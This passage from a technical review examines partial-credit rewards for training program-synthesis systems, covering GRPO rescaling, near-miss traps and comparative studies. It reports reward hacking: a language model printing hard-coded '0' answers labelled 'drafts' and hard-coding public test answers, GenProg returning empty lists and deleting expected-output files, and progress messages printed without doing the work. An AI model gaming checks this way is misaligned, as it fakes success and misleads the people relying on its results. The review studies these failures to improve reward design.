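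*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that dividing by the standard deviation weights problems differently, so the expected update is usually no longer the gradient of the original objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also attributes the change of objective to how the standard deviation is treated, not to subtracting the mean. The leave-one-out method that Li, Liu and colleagues tested alongside GRPO in their pass-rate experiments avoids the problem because it subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward and doesn't rescale the result.

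The division also weakens the protection that an exact-match reward gives against a length bonus. When no program in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the bonus. Four wrong programs of 5, 20, 40 and 60 characters get advantages of +1.27, +0.54, −0.42 and −1.39, so GRPO trains the policy to write shorter programs as strongly as it would train it to write correct ones. A correct program would still have the highest reward, but the policy may become less likely to write one.

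In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected this mechanism when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. Every run that applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, with accuracy falling from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%. When only correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, one run ended at 84.4% and another collapsed to 59.6%. Five runs are too few to show which design is better, especially as one run of the supposedly safer design also collapsed. The explanation is uncertain too, because the formula printed for these runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the paper's analysis relies on the opposite.

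### Does an unreachable optimum matter?

A defender of partial credit can reply that the exact-match reward has the right optimum but gives a search no way to reach it. If a system never samples a correct program, it doesn't matter which reward would rank that program first. In that case, a reward that lets the learner make progress is better, even if its optimum is slightly wrong.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports the first half of this reply. It proves that policy gradient is slow when the policy's outputs all get similar rewards, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. At a success rate of 0.1%, the variance of the exact-match reward is about 0.001. If half of the programs score 0.2 and the other half 0.6, the variance of the partial score is 0.04, or 40 times as much. Higher variance can help the learner raise the score faster, but a higher score doesn't necessarily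 bring the policy closer to a correct program.

The reply therefore holds only if following the partial score also makes success more likely. That can be false even when success is rare at the start. A policy with a success rate of 0.1% finds a correct program about once in 1,000 samples. If training moves it to a near-miss three characters away from any solution, the network described earlier would need about 400 million samples to find one. The initial policy was much better, even though most of its groups gave no signal under exact match.

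Skalse and colleagues' condition is too strict for judging partial scores, since almost any useful one violates it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this criticism and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward. For program synthesis, a reasonable threshold is the share of the policy's programs that were fully correct before training. If training on a partial score leaves the policy below that threshold, the score has done harm, however many near-misses the policy now writes. A designer choosing between rewards needs a stricter baseline, the success rate that exact-match training reaches on the same budget.

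The case for partial credit is strongest when correct programs are very rare and the system checks every candidate before accepting it. It weakens as the learner improves. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of groups of 16 programs already contain both correct and incorrect ones, so the exact-match reward alone can guide most updates. At 50%, nearly every group contains both, and a partial score that still favours a reliable near-miss trains the policy away from correct programs it can already write.

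## Which wrong programs does a partial score reward?

Near-misses cause three kinds of trouble. A trap is a high-scoring program that no small edit can make correct, so a search that reaches it tends to get stuck. Exploitation happens when a learner collects the partial credit and stops attempting the task. Overfitting happens when a program passes all the reward tests but fails held-out tests. Traps and exploitation depend on partial credit, but overfitting can also happen with an exact-match reward, because an overfitted program still gets full marks.

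### Traps

In an example from Schkufza and colleagues, the task is to round a number up to the next power of two, and a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. Over STOKE's default of 32 tests, with 64-bit answers, this program gets 98.4% of the 2,048 bits right.

A program that always returns zero would do even better on STOKE's default inputs. STOKE picks inputs at random unless the user restricts them. For half of all 64-bit numbers, the next power of two is too large to fit in 64 bits. The usual method, which ends by adding 1, returns 0 for these numbers, so always returning zero is exactly right on about half of the tests. The table shows the average results for random inputs.

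| Program | Wrong bits per test | Total over 32 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always returns zero | 0.5 | 16 |
| Returns the input unchanged | 32.5 | 1,040 |
| Usual method without the final addition | 63.5 | 2,032 |
| Usual method | 0 | 0 |

If a search started from the unchanged input and built the usual method one instruction at a time, the Hamming distance would almost double before the last instruction reduced it to zero.

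STOKE's more generous cost function, which gives credit for the right value in the wrong register, doesn't help here. In the paper's runs, a correct answer in the wrong register adds a penalty of 3 per test, while a zero in the right register adds at most 1. The search could therefore compute the correct answer in a spare register without improving its score. STOKE accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it might still assemble the whole calculation by chance and then copy the result into place.

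When synthesis fails, STOKE can still start from the original program and look for a faster version, but a system that has only input-output examples has no working program to start from.

Numerical scores have a similar weakness, as with the earlier program that always prints 128. If the expected values are spread evenly over 0 to 255, its average error is

$$\frac{1}{256}\sum_{v=0}^{255}|v-128| = \frac{8256+8128}{256} = 64$$

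Suppose a program always prints 128 and the expected values are uniformly distributed from 0 to 255. Under the positional score of Abolafia and colleagues, each printed value earns 256 − 64 = 192 points on average, or 75% of the maximum, as long as the program prints the right number of values. If the score counts mismatches instead, the program earns credit only when the expected value is 128, which is 1/256 of the time, or about 0.4%.

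A BF program can do this in 36 characters:

`++++++++[>++++++++++++++++<-],[>.<,]`

The first loop adds 16 to the second cell eight times, which makes 128. The second loop prints 128 once for each input value it reads.

Under the absolute difference, this constant program scores higher than some programs that solve part of the task. A program that gets a fifth of the values exactly right and prints random bytes for the rest scores about 73%. It would have to get more than a quarter of them right to beat the constant program. Under a mismatch count, a fifth would be enough to put it far ahead.

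Whether a search gets stuck on a high-scoring constant program also depends on how many edits would make the program correct. Deleting the `>` and `<` around the `.` is enough if the task is to copy the input, but sorting the input needs comparisons that the program lacks and that a few edits won't add.

A mismatch count can also reward a program that always prints the same value. The best constant is the most common expected value, so if 90% of the expected values are 0, a program that prints only zeros scores 90%.

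*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) used a sorting score that is harder to exploit in this way. It measured the output's absolute difference from both the sorted list and the reverse-sorted list, and combined the two into a score of 1 for a sorted list and −1 for a reversed one. For the numbers 1 to 5, a list of five 3s is at distance 6 from both, so comparing the two distances gives it no advantage. The first distance alone would place it halfway between the worst order and the best.

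### Exploitation

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) found that a language model learned to earn partial credit. Their system trains models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran, and normally uses an exact-match reward. To try partial credit, they trained Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve competition problems in Lua. A program that passed every test still earned 1, but one that ran without an error and printed a wrong answer earned 0.2.

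The trained models were tested on problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on 105 held-out problems from Codeforces, the competition site where the training problems came from. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed all tests.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Held-out Codeforces problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 18.57 | 13.33 |
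| Partial credit, run 2 | 20.16 | 15.62 |

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues looked at some of the programs and found that many ignored the problem, for example by printing a hard-coded "0". The model often labeled such a program a "draft" answer.

The Codeforces results are stronger evidence than the LiveCodeBench results, where the gap is smaller and the exact-match model was the best of 16 Lua runs with various settings. Those runs scored between 19.4 and 23.0, a range that includes the second partial-credit run. Both partial-credit runs also scored much higher than the untrained model, which scored 11. The model therefore kept learning to solve problems under partial credit, and probably gave up mainly on the ones that were hard for it.

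A short calculation shows when giving up pays. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, crashes or runs out of time with probability $c$, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time, ignoring the rare case where 0 is correct. The honest attempt earns more on average only if

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p-c) > 0.2, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{4}$$

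If 40% of honest attempts crash, the model has to solve the problem more than 10% of the time for honesty to pay.

Setting the partial credit as low as 0.2 does little to stop GRPO, the training method used here, from reinforcing wrong programs. If some programs in a group crash and the rest print a wrong answer, GRPO's rescaling gives the wrong answers the same advantage they would get if they had earned full credit.

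Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and models learned to hard-code their answers. They decided against partial credit and found that exact match could work even when success was very rare. The untrained model solved the Fortran training problems in 0.09% of attempts. Training began with several steps of zero reward, but 6.64% of the programs written over the whole run were correct. A list of Fortran tips in the prompt helped the model get started.

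*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a learner might stop improving once it earns partial credit. It considers outputs that must satisfy two constraints. The reward is either 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, or 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. The analysis suggests that partial credit can make the policy stall on half-right outputs if they are noticeably more likely than fully correct ones at the start.

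The mechanism is easy to see in a policy with one adjustable weight for each kind of output. The expected policy-gradient update to a weight is proportional to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose 30% of outputs are half-right, 0.1% are fully correct and the rest earn nothing. The average reward under partial credit is 0.151, so the updates are

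$$0.3 \times (0.5-0.151) = 0.105 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times (1-0.151) = 0.00085$$

The weight for half-right outputs grows more than 120 times as fast. Under the all-or-nothing reward, only the weight for fully correct outputs grows, but slowly.

This doesn't always happen. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that both rewards tend to work well when the two constraints are about equally likely at the start. In some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model still learned both quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

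### Paying 0.6 for printing anything

The tiered score in SecureCodeRL gives a reward of 0.6 to the one-line program `print(0)` on nearly every problem, three times as much as Agnostics gives for the same behaviour.

The full reward for `print(0)` is even higher. It gives this functional score a weight of 0.6 and a security score a weight of 0.4. The security score comes from Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python code. Since `print(0)` contains nothing risky, it earns $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76$ in total, compared with 1 for a safe and correct program.

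An honest attempt has to be very reliable to beat that. Let $q$ be the average share of tests that honest attempts pass, $s$ the share with a syntax error and $c$ the share that crash when run. If the other programs all print something, honest attempts earn more than `print(0)` only if

$$q > c + 1.5\,s$$

Even the best model in the trial wrote valid Python for only 60% of prompts. With $s$ at 40%, its attempts would have to pass more than 60% of tests on average, even if none of the valid programs crashed.

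Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on example solutions, then used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to produce three more versions.

| Version | Valid Python | Prompts with at least one test passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on examples only | 45% | 0% |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% |
| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% |

PPO-continue started from a checkpoint of PPO-simple. Sijwali and Saha take its result as a sign that partial credit can help a learner reach its first success. But the 5% represents a single prompt, and two of the three PPO versions produced valid code less often than the model they started from.

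We also can't tell from the trial whether the models exploited the score, because the paper doesn't report how many programs printed something or whether their output depended on the input. The average rewards don't help, because they must come from a different functional score, perhaps the plain pass rate. They are 0.40 for the first three versions and 0.41 for the last, and every program got full marks for security, which alone contributes 0.40. Valid Python should earn at least 0.2 on the functional score, so a model that writes it 60% of the time should have an average total reward of at least 0.47.

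The two studies are consistent. Agnostics compared partial credit with exact match and found that partial credit did harm. SecureCodeRL gave wrong answers more reward but didn't run the comparison that could have revealed such harm.

### Overfitting

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty C programs by genetic programming, produced an older example of a wrong program with a high score. Its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the numbers from the input. GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

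The empty list passed the tests completely, so this was not exploitation of partial credit. An exact-match reward based on the same tests would also have given it full marks. A positional score compares the output with the correct list, so it would have given the empty list zero.

In another experiment, the fitness function did measure the difference between a program's output and the correct output, but the programs could change the text files that held the correct output. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave a perfect score to that program and to the others in its generation.

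*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. Given five tests, GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. It produced a high-quality repair once a sixth test was added.

Better tests often leave the system with no solution, though. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the repairs GenProg had reported for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs they examined gave correct outputs even on the original test inputs. Some of the tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. Of the 110 repairs that did give correct outputs on those inputs, 104 amounted to a single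 deletion of functionality, and GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105 defects. When Qi and colleagues fixed the tests, added new ones that exposed the bad repairs and reran GenProg on those cases, it found no repairs.

They suggest that GenProg's possible edits may not have included a correct repair, or that its search may have been too weak to find one. Most of the faulty programs already passed every test except one, so the fitness function couldn't distinguish a program that was close to a repair from one that was not. In these cases, fitness based on the pass rate was hardly more informative than exact match.

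In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) accept that some program can always satisfy an incomplete specification without generalising to the full one. They argue, however, that deleting functionality can sometimes be acceptable. They describe a repair that closed a security hole in PHP, a language for web pages, but disabled some text replacements. When they replayed past requests, the share of PHP responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Such a repair may be useful in an emergency, but it isn't what a user of program synthesis asks for.

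Held-out tests can detect overfitting, as they did in the 18 BF programs that passed the training tests for the task of deleting every 1. Smith, Barr and colleagues criticise earlier studies of program repair for judging repairs on the same tests that guided the search, because those tests can't separate correct repairs from overfitted ones.

### What makes a score exploitable?

A score is easy to exploit if a program can earn credit without reading its input, for example by printing "0" or returning an empty list. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. For a partial score, a designer should ask how much such programs would earn and whether the untrained model's honest attempts would earn more. In Agnostics, a score of 0.2 was too high because an honest attempt that failed could earn no more than that.

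Credit for reaching a stage is especially easy to exploit, because a program can often produce the signs of having reached a stage without doing the work. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a reward for programs that have to load data, train a model and run it on a test set. A complete failure scores −10, and each expected progress message in the terminal, such as one reporting that data was loaded, adds 0.1. If the learner can write these messages itself, its program can print all of them without opening a data file.

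Under the pass rate, a program that always prints the same answer earns credit only on tests that expect that answer. This makes the pass rate fairly safe for problems with many possible answers, but on a yes/no problem with balanced tests, always printing "yes" earns half the credit.

Checking programs that ignore their input misses some wrong programs. A program that hard-codes the answers to several public tests has to read the input to select which answer to print. The BF program that copies a list instead of reversing it also reads every value, and it can still earn 99.4% of the maximum. The check can also flag a correct program. The HELLO task has no input, so a correct program prints the same word every time.

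## Does partial credit lead to more correct programs?

Near-misses would be acceptable if training on partial credit still produced more correct programs. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on language models, with conflicting results. Most rewarded a program for the fraction of tests it passed. Others rewarded a program's text for resembling a reference solution. Only a few scored how close an output was to the right one, which is the kind of credit Hamming distance gives.

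### Pass rate against exact match

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and a similar collection, LeetCodeDataset, and tested them on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. Only the reward differed between paired runs. They used GRPO to train all three models, and also trained one with RLOO, the leave-one-out method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

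The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. With 16 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes every test.

| Model and method | Exact match, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Exact match, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
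| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main setting (the first row), the pass-rate run was clearly ahead early in training, but the exact-match run caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division magnifies the differences between failing programs while correct ones are scarce.

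With 16 attempts, pass rate scored about two points lower than exact match in every row. This is only weak evidence of harm, since two points is about eight problems. In the main setting, the exact-match model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model didn't, and the reverse happened for 8. If each of these 23 problems were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time.

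The evidence that pass rate brought no large benefit is stronger. On the training problems, where a denser reward should help most, the two models had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, 97% of the time. Both failed on 774 of these problems.

Li and colleagues also tried two modified rewards in the main setting. The first gave more weight to harder tests, judging difficulty by how often three models of varying ability passed each test. It reached 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. The second used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and exact match for the other 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using exact match throughout. The weighting scheme imitates one used for Xiaomi's MiMo model. The details of that scheme aren't public, so the original might do better. All the runs used the same training hyperparameters, and tuning them separately for each reward could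 change the comparison.

### Why the denser reward didn't help

Pass rate would add little if programs tended to pass all of a problem's tests or none of them. Li and colleagues checked this in the main pass-rate run and found that, among groups whose rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Because the reward was dense, they then looked at the direction of the updates.

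They took an early checkpoint and selected groups in which no program passed every test. Exact match gives no signal there, so pass rate should have its greatest advantage. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct solution $y^*$ for each problem, and they kept the 392 problems for which it found one. They then made one small GRPO update on each group and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solution:

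$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y^* \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update. For a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i} A_i\,k_i, \qquad k_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

$k_i$ measures how much training on program $y_i$ also raises the probability of the correct solution. GRPO's advantages $A_i$ add up to zero within a group, so if every program had the same $k_i$, their effects on the correct solution would cancel, however finely the reward graded the programs. The update raises the probability of the correct solution only if higher-scoring programs also tend to have higher $k_i$.

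In the experiment, $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. As a control, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct solution to each group and gave it a reward of 1. $\Delta$ was then noticeably more positive under both pass rate and exact match. This increase was expected because the added program paraphrased the target, but it shows that the probe can detect progress. The probe follows only one solution, written by another model, so it could miss progress towards a correct program that works differently.

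They also updated the model on one program at a time, for 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some of these updates raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so they largely cancelled out when combined.

To find out why, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs in their group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one.

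One problem asks for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers in a grid, modulo 12345. A harmful program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number in turn. This is too slow on large grids, because the product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers has about 900,000 digits, but the program still passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program kept the product small by taking remainders as it went. It had a logical error and scored lower, although Li and colleagues consider it more useful to learn from.

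Suppose a group of four contains these two programs, the second passes 20% of the tests, and the other two pass none. The slow program's advantage is +1.68 and the more useful program's is −0.17, so GRPO makes the slow approach more likely and the useful one less likely. Li and colleagues found a harmful program with a positive advantage alongside a helpful one with a negative advantage in 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%).

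That last figure depends heavily on the judge. The original prompt included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced the judge's verdicts. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven other combinations of prompt and judge, using GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of groups with conflicting advantages fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%. The share in which a harmful program ranked first was steadier, at 28.8% to 37.4%. In most groups with both kinds of program, the best helpful one scored at least as high as the best harmful one, so pass rate is of some use as a guide. But it was wrong often enough to explain much of the cancellation.

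### Credit for passing the smaller tests

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) also studied slow programs in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems and sorted each problem's tests by input length. A program earned a partial reward of 1/6 if it passed every test with an input of up to 100 characters, 2/6 if it passed every test up to 1,000, and so on up to 5/6 for a million characters. It earned 1 if it passed all tests.

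This differs from the pass rate because a program that fails on a small input gets no credit for larger ones. If it fails one of the smallest tests, it earns 0 even if it passes everything else. A correct but slow program can still earn several sixths of the credit.

Training was smoother with the partial reward, but the final solve rate was no higher. A continuous version gave credit according to the length $s$ of the smallest input on which the program failed:

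$$R = \frac{\log_{10}s - 2}{4}$$

for lengths from 100 up to a million. A program that first fails at 10,000 characters earns 0.5. This version did slightly worse than the one with six levels.

The main experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues trained separate models with all-or-nothing rewards that ignored tests above a certain size. The laxest reward used only the smallest inputs, so it was easier to earn than one that required exact matches on all tests. On hard problems, lax rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, while strict rewards led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same.

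To explain why partial credit didn't improve on this trade-off, Zheng and colleagues note that the six-level reward is exactly the average of six all-or-nothing rewards, one for each size limit. They then consider a simplified form of training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy for a reward $R$ is then proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With an average of six rewards in the exponent, the result is a geometric mean:

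$$\pi^*_{\text{partial}} \propto \left(\pi^*_1\,\pi^*_2\cdots\pi^*_6\right)^{1/6}$$

where $\pi^*_1$ to $\pi^*_6$ are the best policies for the separate rewards. Partial credit therefore blends policies that all-or-nothing rewards could have produced.

Zheng and colleagues offer this as intuition, since their training had no such penalty. It also describes where training would end if it ran to perfection, whereas the usual argument for partial credit is that it helps a learner get there. They also argue that the reward contains no new information because it depends only on the same test results. But exact match discards most of those results, so the partial score does give the learner more information, though not the reason a program failed.

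Giving the model more of that information had a modest effect. In another experiment, the model was given its failed program with statistics about the failures and allowed to try again. It solved 62.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 61.2% for a control that got extra attempts without the feedback. On the hard problems alone, the two scored practically the same.

### A warm-up for problems the model never solves

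*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contains the strongest result in favour of partial credit. Sun and colleagues built the DELTA benchmark partly from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. A program can read and remove colours at the front of the tape, add colours at the end, and accept or reject the robot. In the HAS family of problems, it must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

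Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its success rate was probably below about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 other problems of the same kind, under three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Exact match | No progress |
| Pass rate | Score rose for about 100 steps, then levelled off with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
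| Pass rate, then exact match | Under 1% correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Neither reward worked alone. The pass rate may have levelled off because these tests have only two outcomes, so a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests that expect acceptance.

Even a tiny success rate can be enough to learn from once the reward switches to exact match. With 768 programs per step and a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program would appear about once in 13 steps, or roughly 35 times in 450 steps. Under exact match, a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9. Under pass rate, if eight of the other programs pass half of the tests and seven pass 90%, the correct program's advantage is only +1.4, while each of the seven near-misses gets +0.9. In total, the policy then moves more strongly towards the near-misses than towards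 the correct program.

The warm-up didn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family, the pass rate rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. On REGEX, which the model could occasionally solve from the start, rewarding pass rate for 100 steps and then exact match gave faster and steadier progress than rewarding exact match alone.

Partial credit wasn't the only way to get the model started on HAS. Sun and colleagues got it to master HAS almost completely by training it first on basic problems and then on REGEX, which also involves finding patterns in the tape. Replacing REGEX with COMPR, an equally difficult family about comparing numbers, didn't work. Warming up with partial credit has the practical advantage of not requiring a suitable related family.

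### Similarity to a reference solution

Running tests for large software projects takes a lot of computation, and many projects lack a ready-made environment in which to run them. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) therefore based its reward on the text of a program. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was given a bug report and the relevant files, and proposed a patch. The reward was the patch's similarity to the one the project's developers had accepted, as measured by Python's *difflib*, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format.

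The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 real, human-checked software issues in SWE-bench Verified when used in a system that generated and tested many candidate patches. In a simpler test, it received the files that needed changing and proposed a single patch.

| Model | Correct format | Issues repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained on example solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
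| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the untrained model came from learning the format. Of the issues for which each model produced a correctly formatted answer, the untrained model repaired 44% and the model trained on similarity repaired 36%. The two percentages cover different sets of issues, and the untrained model may have got the format right mainly on easy ones, so the lower percentage doesn't show that training made the repairs worse.

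Wei and colleagues also compared the similarity reward with a discrete reward, which was 1 only if the patch was identical to the developers' patch. The model learned the format about equally well with both, but it repaired bugs better with the similarity reward. The average discrete reward was still about zero at the end of training, because developers can fix the same bug in many ways and the model almost never reproduced their exact text.

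The comparison between the two text rewards is fair, but requiring identical text is much stricter than requiring an exact match on tests. A correct patch with a renamed variable could pass every test but would earn 0 under the discrete reward. The experiment therefore shows that partial credit can improve on a reward that almost no correct program would earn, but not that a similarity reward beats one for passing all tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

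A later experiment supports this concern. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared text similarity and a language model's judgement of whether two patches were similar in meaning as rewards, and found that the language model's judgement led to better repairs. Text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, and adjusting the reward to account for this improved the results.

Database queries raise the same problem. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of $1/(x+1)$ for a query that differs from the reference in $x$ places. A correct query with three harmless differences would earn 0.25, less than the 0.5 earned by a wrong query with one serious mistake.

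### Credit for matching cells

Databases also provide the closest modern case to a Hamming-style reward. A query in the database language SQL returns a table, and a designer can compare its cells with those of the correct table. In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn questions into queries, using the average of three scores as the reward. Precision is the share of returned columns that belong in the answer, recall is the share of required columns that the query returned, and cardinality compares the numbers of rows.

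In one example, a query returns every required column but adds a column of surnames, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. It also leaves out a filter and returns too many rows, which gives it a cardinality score of 0.4. The average of these three scores is 0.63, while exact match would give 0.

These scores give credit for the right content wherever it appears, so they are more lenient than Hamming distance. They also reward queries that return too much. Suppose the answer is one column of ten rows, and a query returns a whole table of ten columns and 100 rows. Its recall is 1 and its other two scores are 0.1, so it earns 0.4 without narrowing down the columns or rows.

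Papicchio and colleagues report that partial scores led to consistently better results. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, training with the partial reward raised the share of returned tables that exactly matched the correct one from 47.6% to 56.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8.9% to 25.4% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. These gains are relative to the same models before this training, and training with exact match would presumably have produced some of the improvement too.

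They also found that mixing partial credit with exact match did worse, which they attribute to the mixture diluting the partial score. This explanation is doubtful for GRPO. If no query in a group is correct, the mixture multiplies every partial score by the same constant, and GRPO's division cancels that constant (apart from the small rewards for correct formatting). The mixture mainly affects groups that contain a correct query, where it widens the gap between correct and nearly correct queries. If this wider gap is why the mixture did worse, the nearly correct queries were worth learning from even when a correct one was available.

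Other work on database queries is less encouraging. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one successful system, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, deliberately used exact match because partial rewards made training unstable. The paper also estimates how well different rewards separate queries that contain a given type of error from queries that don't. On a scale from 0 to 1, exact match scored 0.52 for errors in filter conditions, and a mixture of partial scores got 0.55. For errors in choosing tables and columns, exact match scored 0.35 and the mixture got 0.48. The mixture combined exact match with measures such as text overlap and a language model's verdict, so it wasn't a cell-match score. The estimates also come from published error statistics for systems that hadn't trained with any of these rewards.

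Comparing finished systems doesn't show whether partial credit leads to more correct programs. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) charts the accuracy of several systems alongside their reward designs, but the systems also differ in model size and training method.

Hamming distance would suit puzzles with grid outputs even better, because every cell has a fixed place. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a program-synthesis system for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of such puzzles, and evaluates it partly by the share of correct cells, though a puzzle counts as solved only if the whole grid is right. The share of correct cells could serve as a reward, but using it to evaluate a system doesn't show whether training on it would help.

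### A learner that revises its attempts

In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) kept the code-writing model fixed and trained a small policy to improve the prompt. At each step, the policy could keep the prompt, change some of its words or have another model rewrite it. The reward was the program's pass rate, or −1 if it passed no tests and −2 if it failed to run.

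The paper reports that partial credit led to better results than exact match, which made training slower and less steady, but it gives no figures for the exact-match run. Only the partial-credit reward included penalties for failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

The partial reward also has a flaw. The policy receives it at every step until a program passes all tests, which ends the episode. A policy that stays at a pass rate of 0.67 for two steps receives 1.34 in total, more than the 1 it would get for succeeding immediately. The policy still learned despite this flaw. On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the trained policy solved 57.6% of problems with one of the code-writing models, compared with 31.1% for choosing at random among the same three actions.

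### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if the studies are sorted by whether the model could learn anything from the all-or-nothing reward alone. The table includes the earlier Lua experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, in which partial credit led the model to print hard-coded answers.

| Study | Credit for | Could the all-or-nothing reward teach the task? | Effect of partial credit |
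| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Pass rate | Yes | No clear gain |
| Zheng and colleagues | Passing smaller tests | Yes | No gain |
| Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues | Running without an error | Yes | Fewer correct programs |
| Sun and colleagues, HAS | Pass rate as a warm-up | No | From none solved to nearly all |
| Wei and colleagues | Similar text | Hardly, since it required identical text | Better repairs |
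| Papicchio and colleagues | Matching cells | Probably | Better results reported |
| Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues | Pass rate, with penalties | Slowly | Better results reported |

The clearest contrast is between HAS and the two-stage run by Li and colleagues. Both used pass rate first and exact match afterwards, but only the HAS run benefited from the pass-rate warm-up. On the competition problems, enough programs already earned the exact-match reward for the model to learn from, so the warm-up had little to add. But this doesn't account for the 774 training problems that neither main model solved, where a warm-up might have been expected to help.

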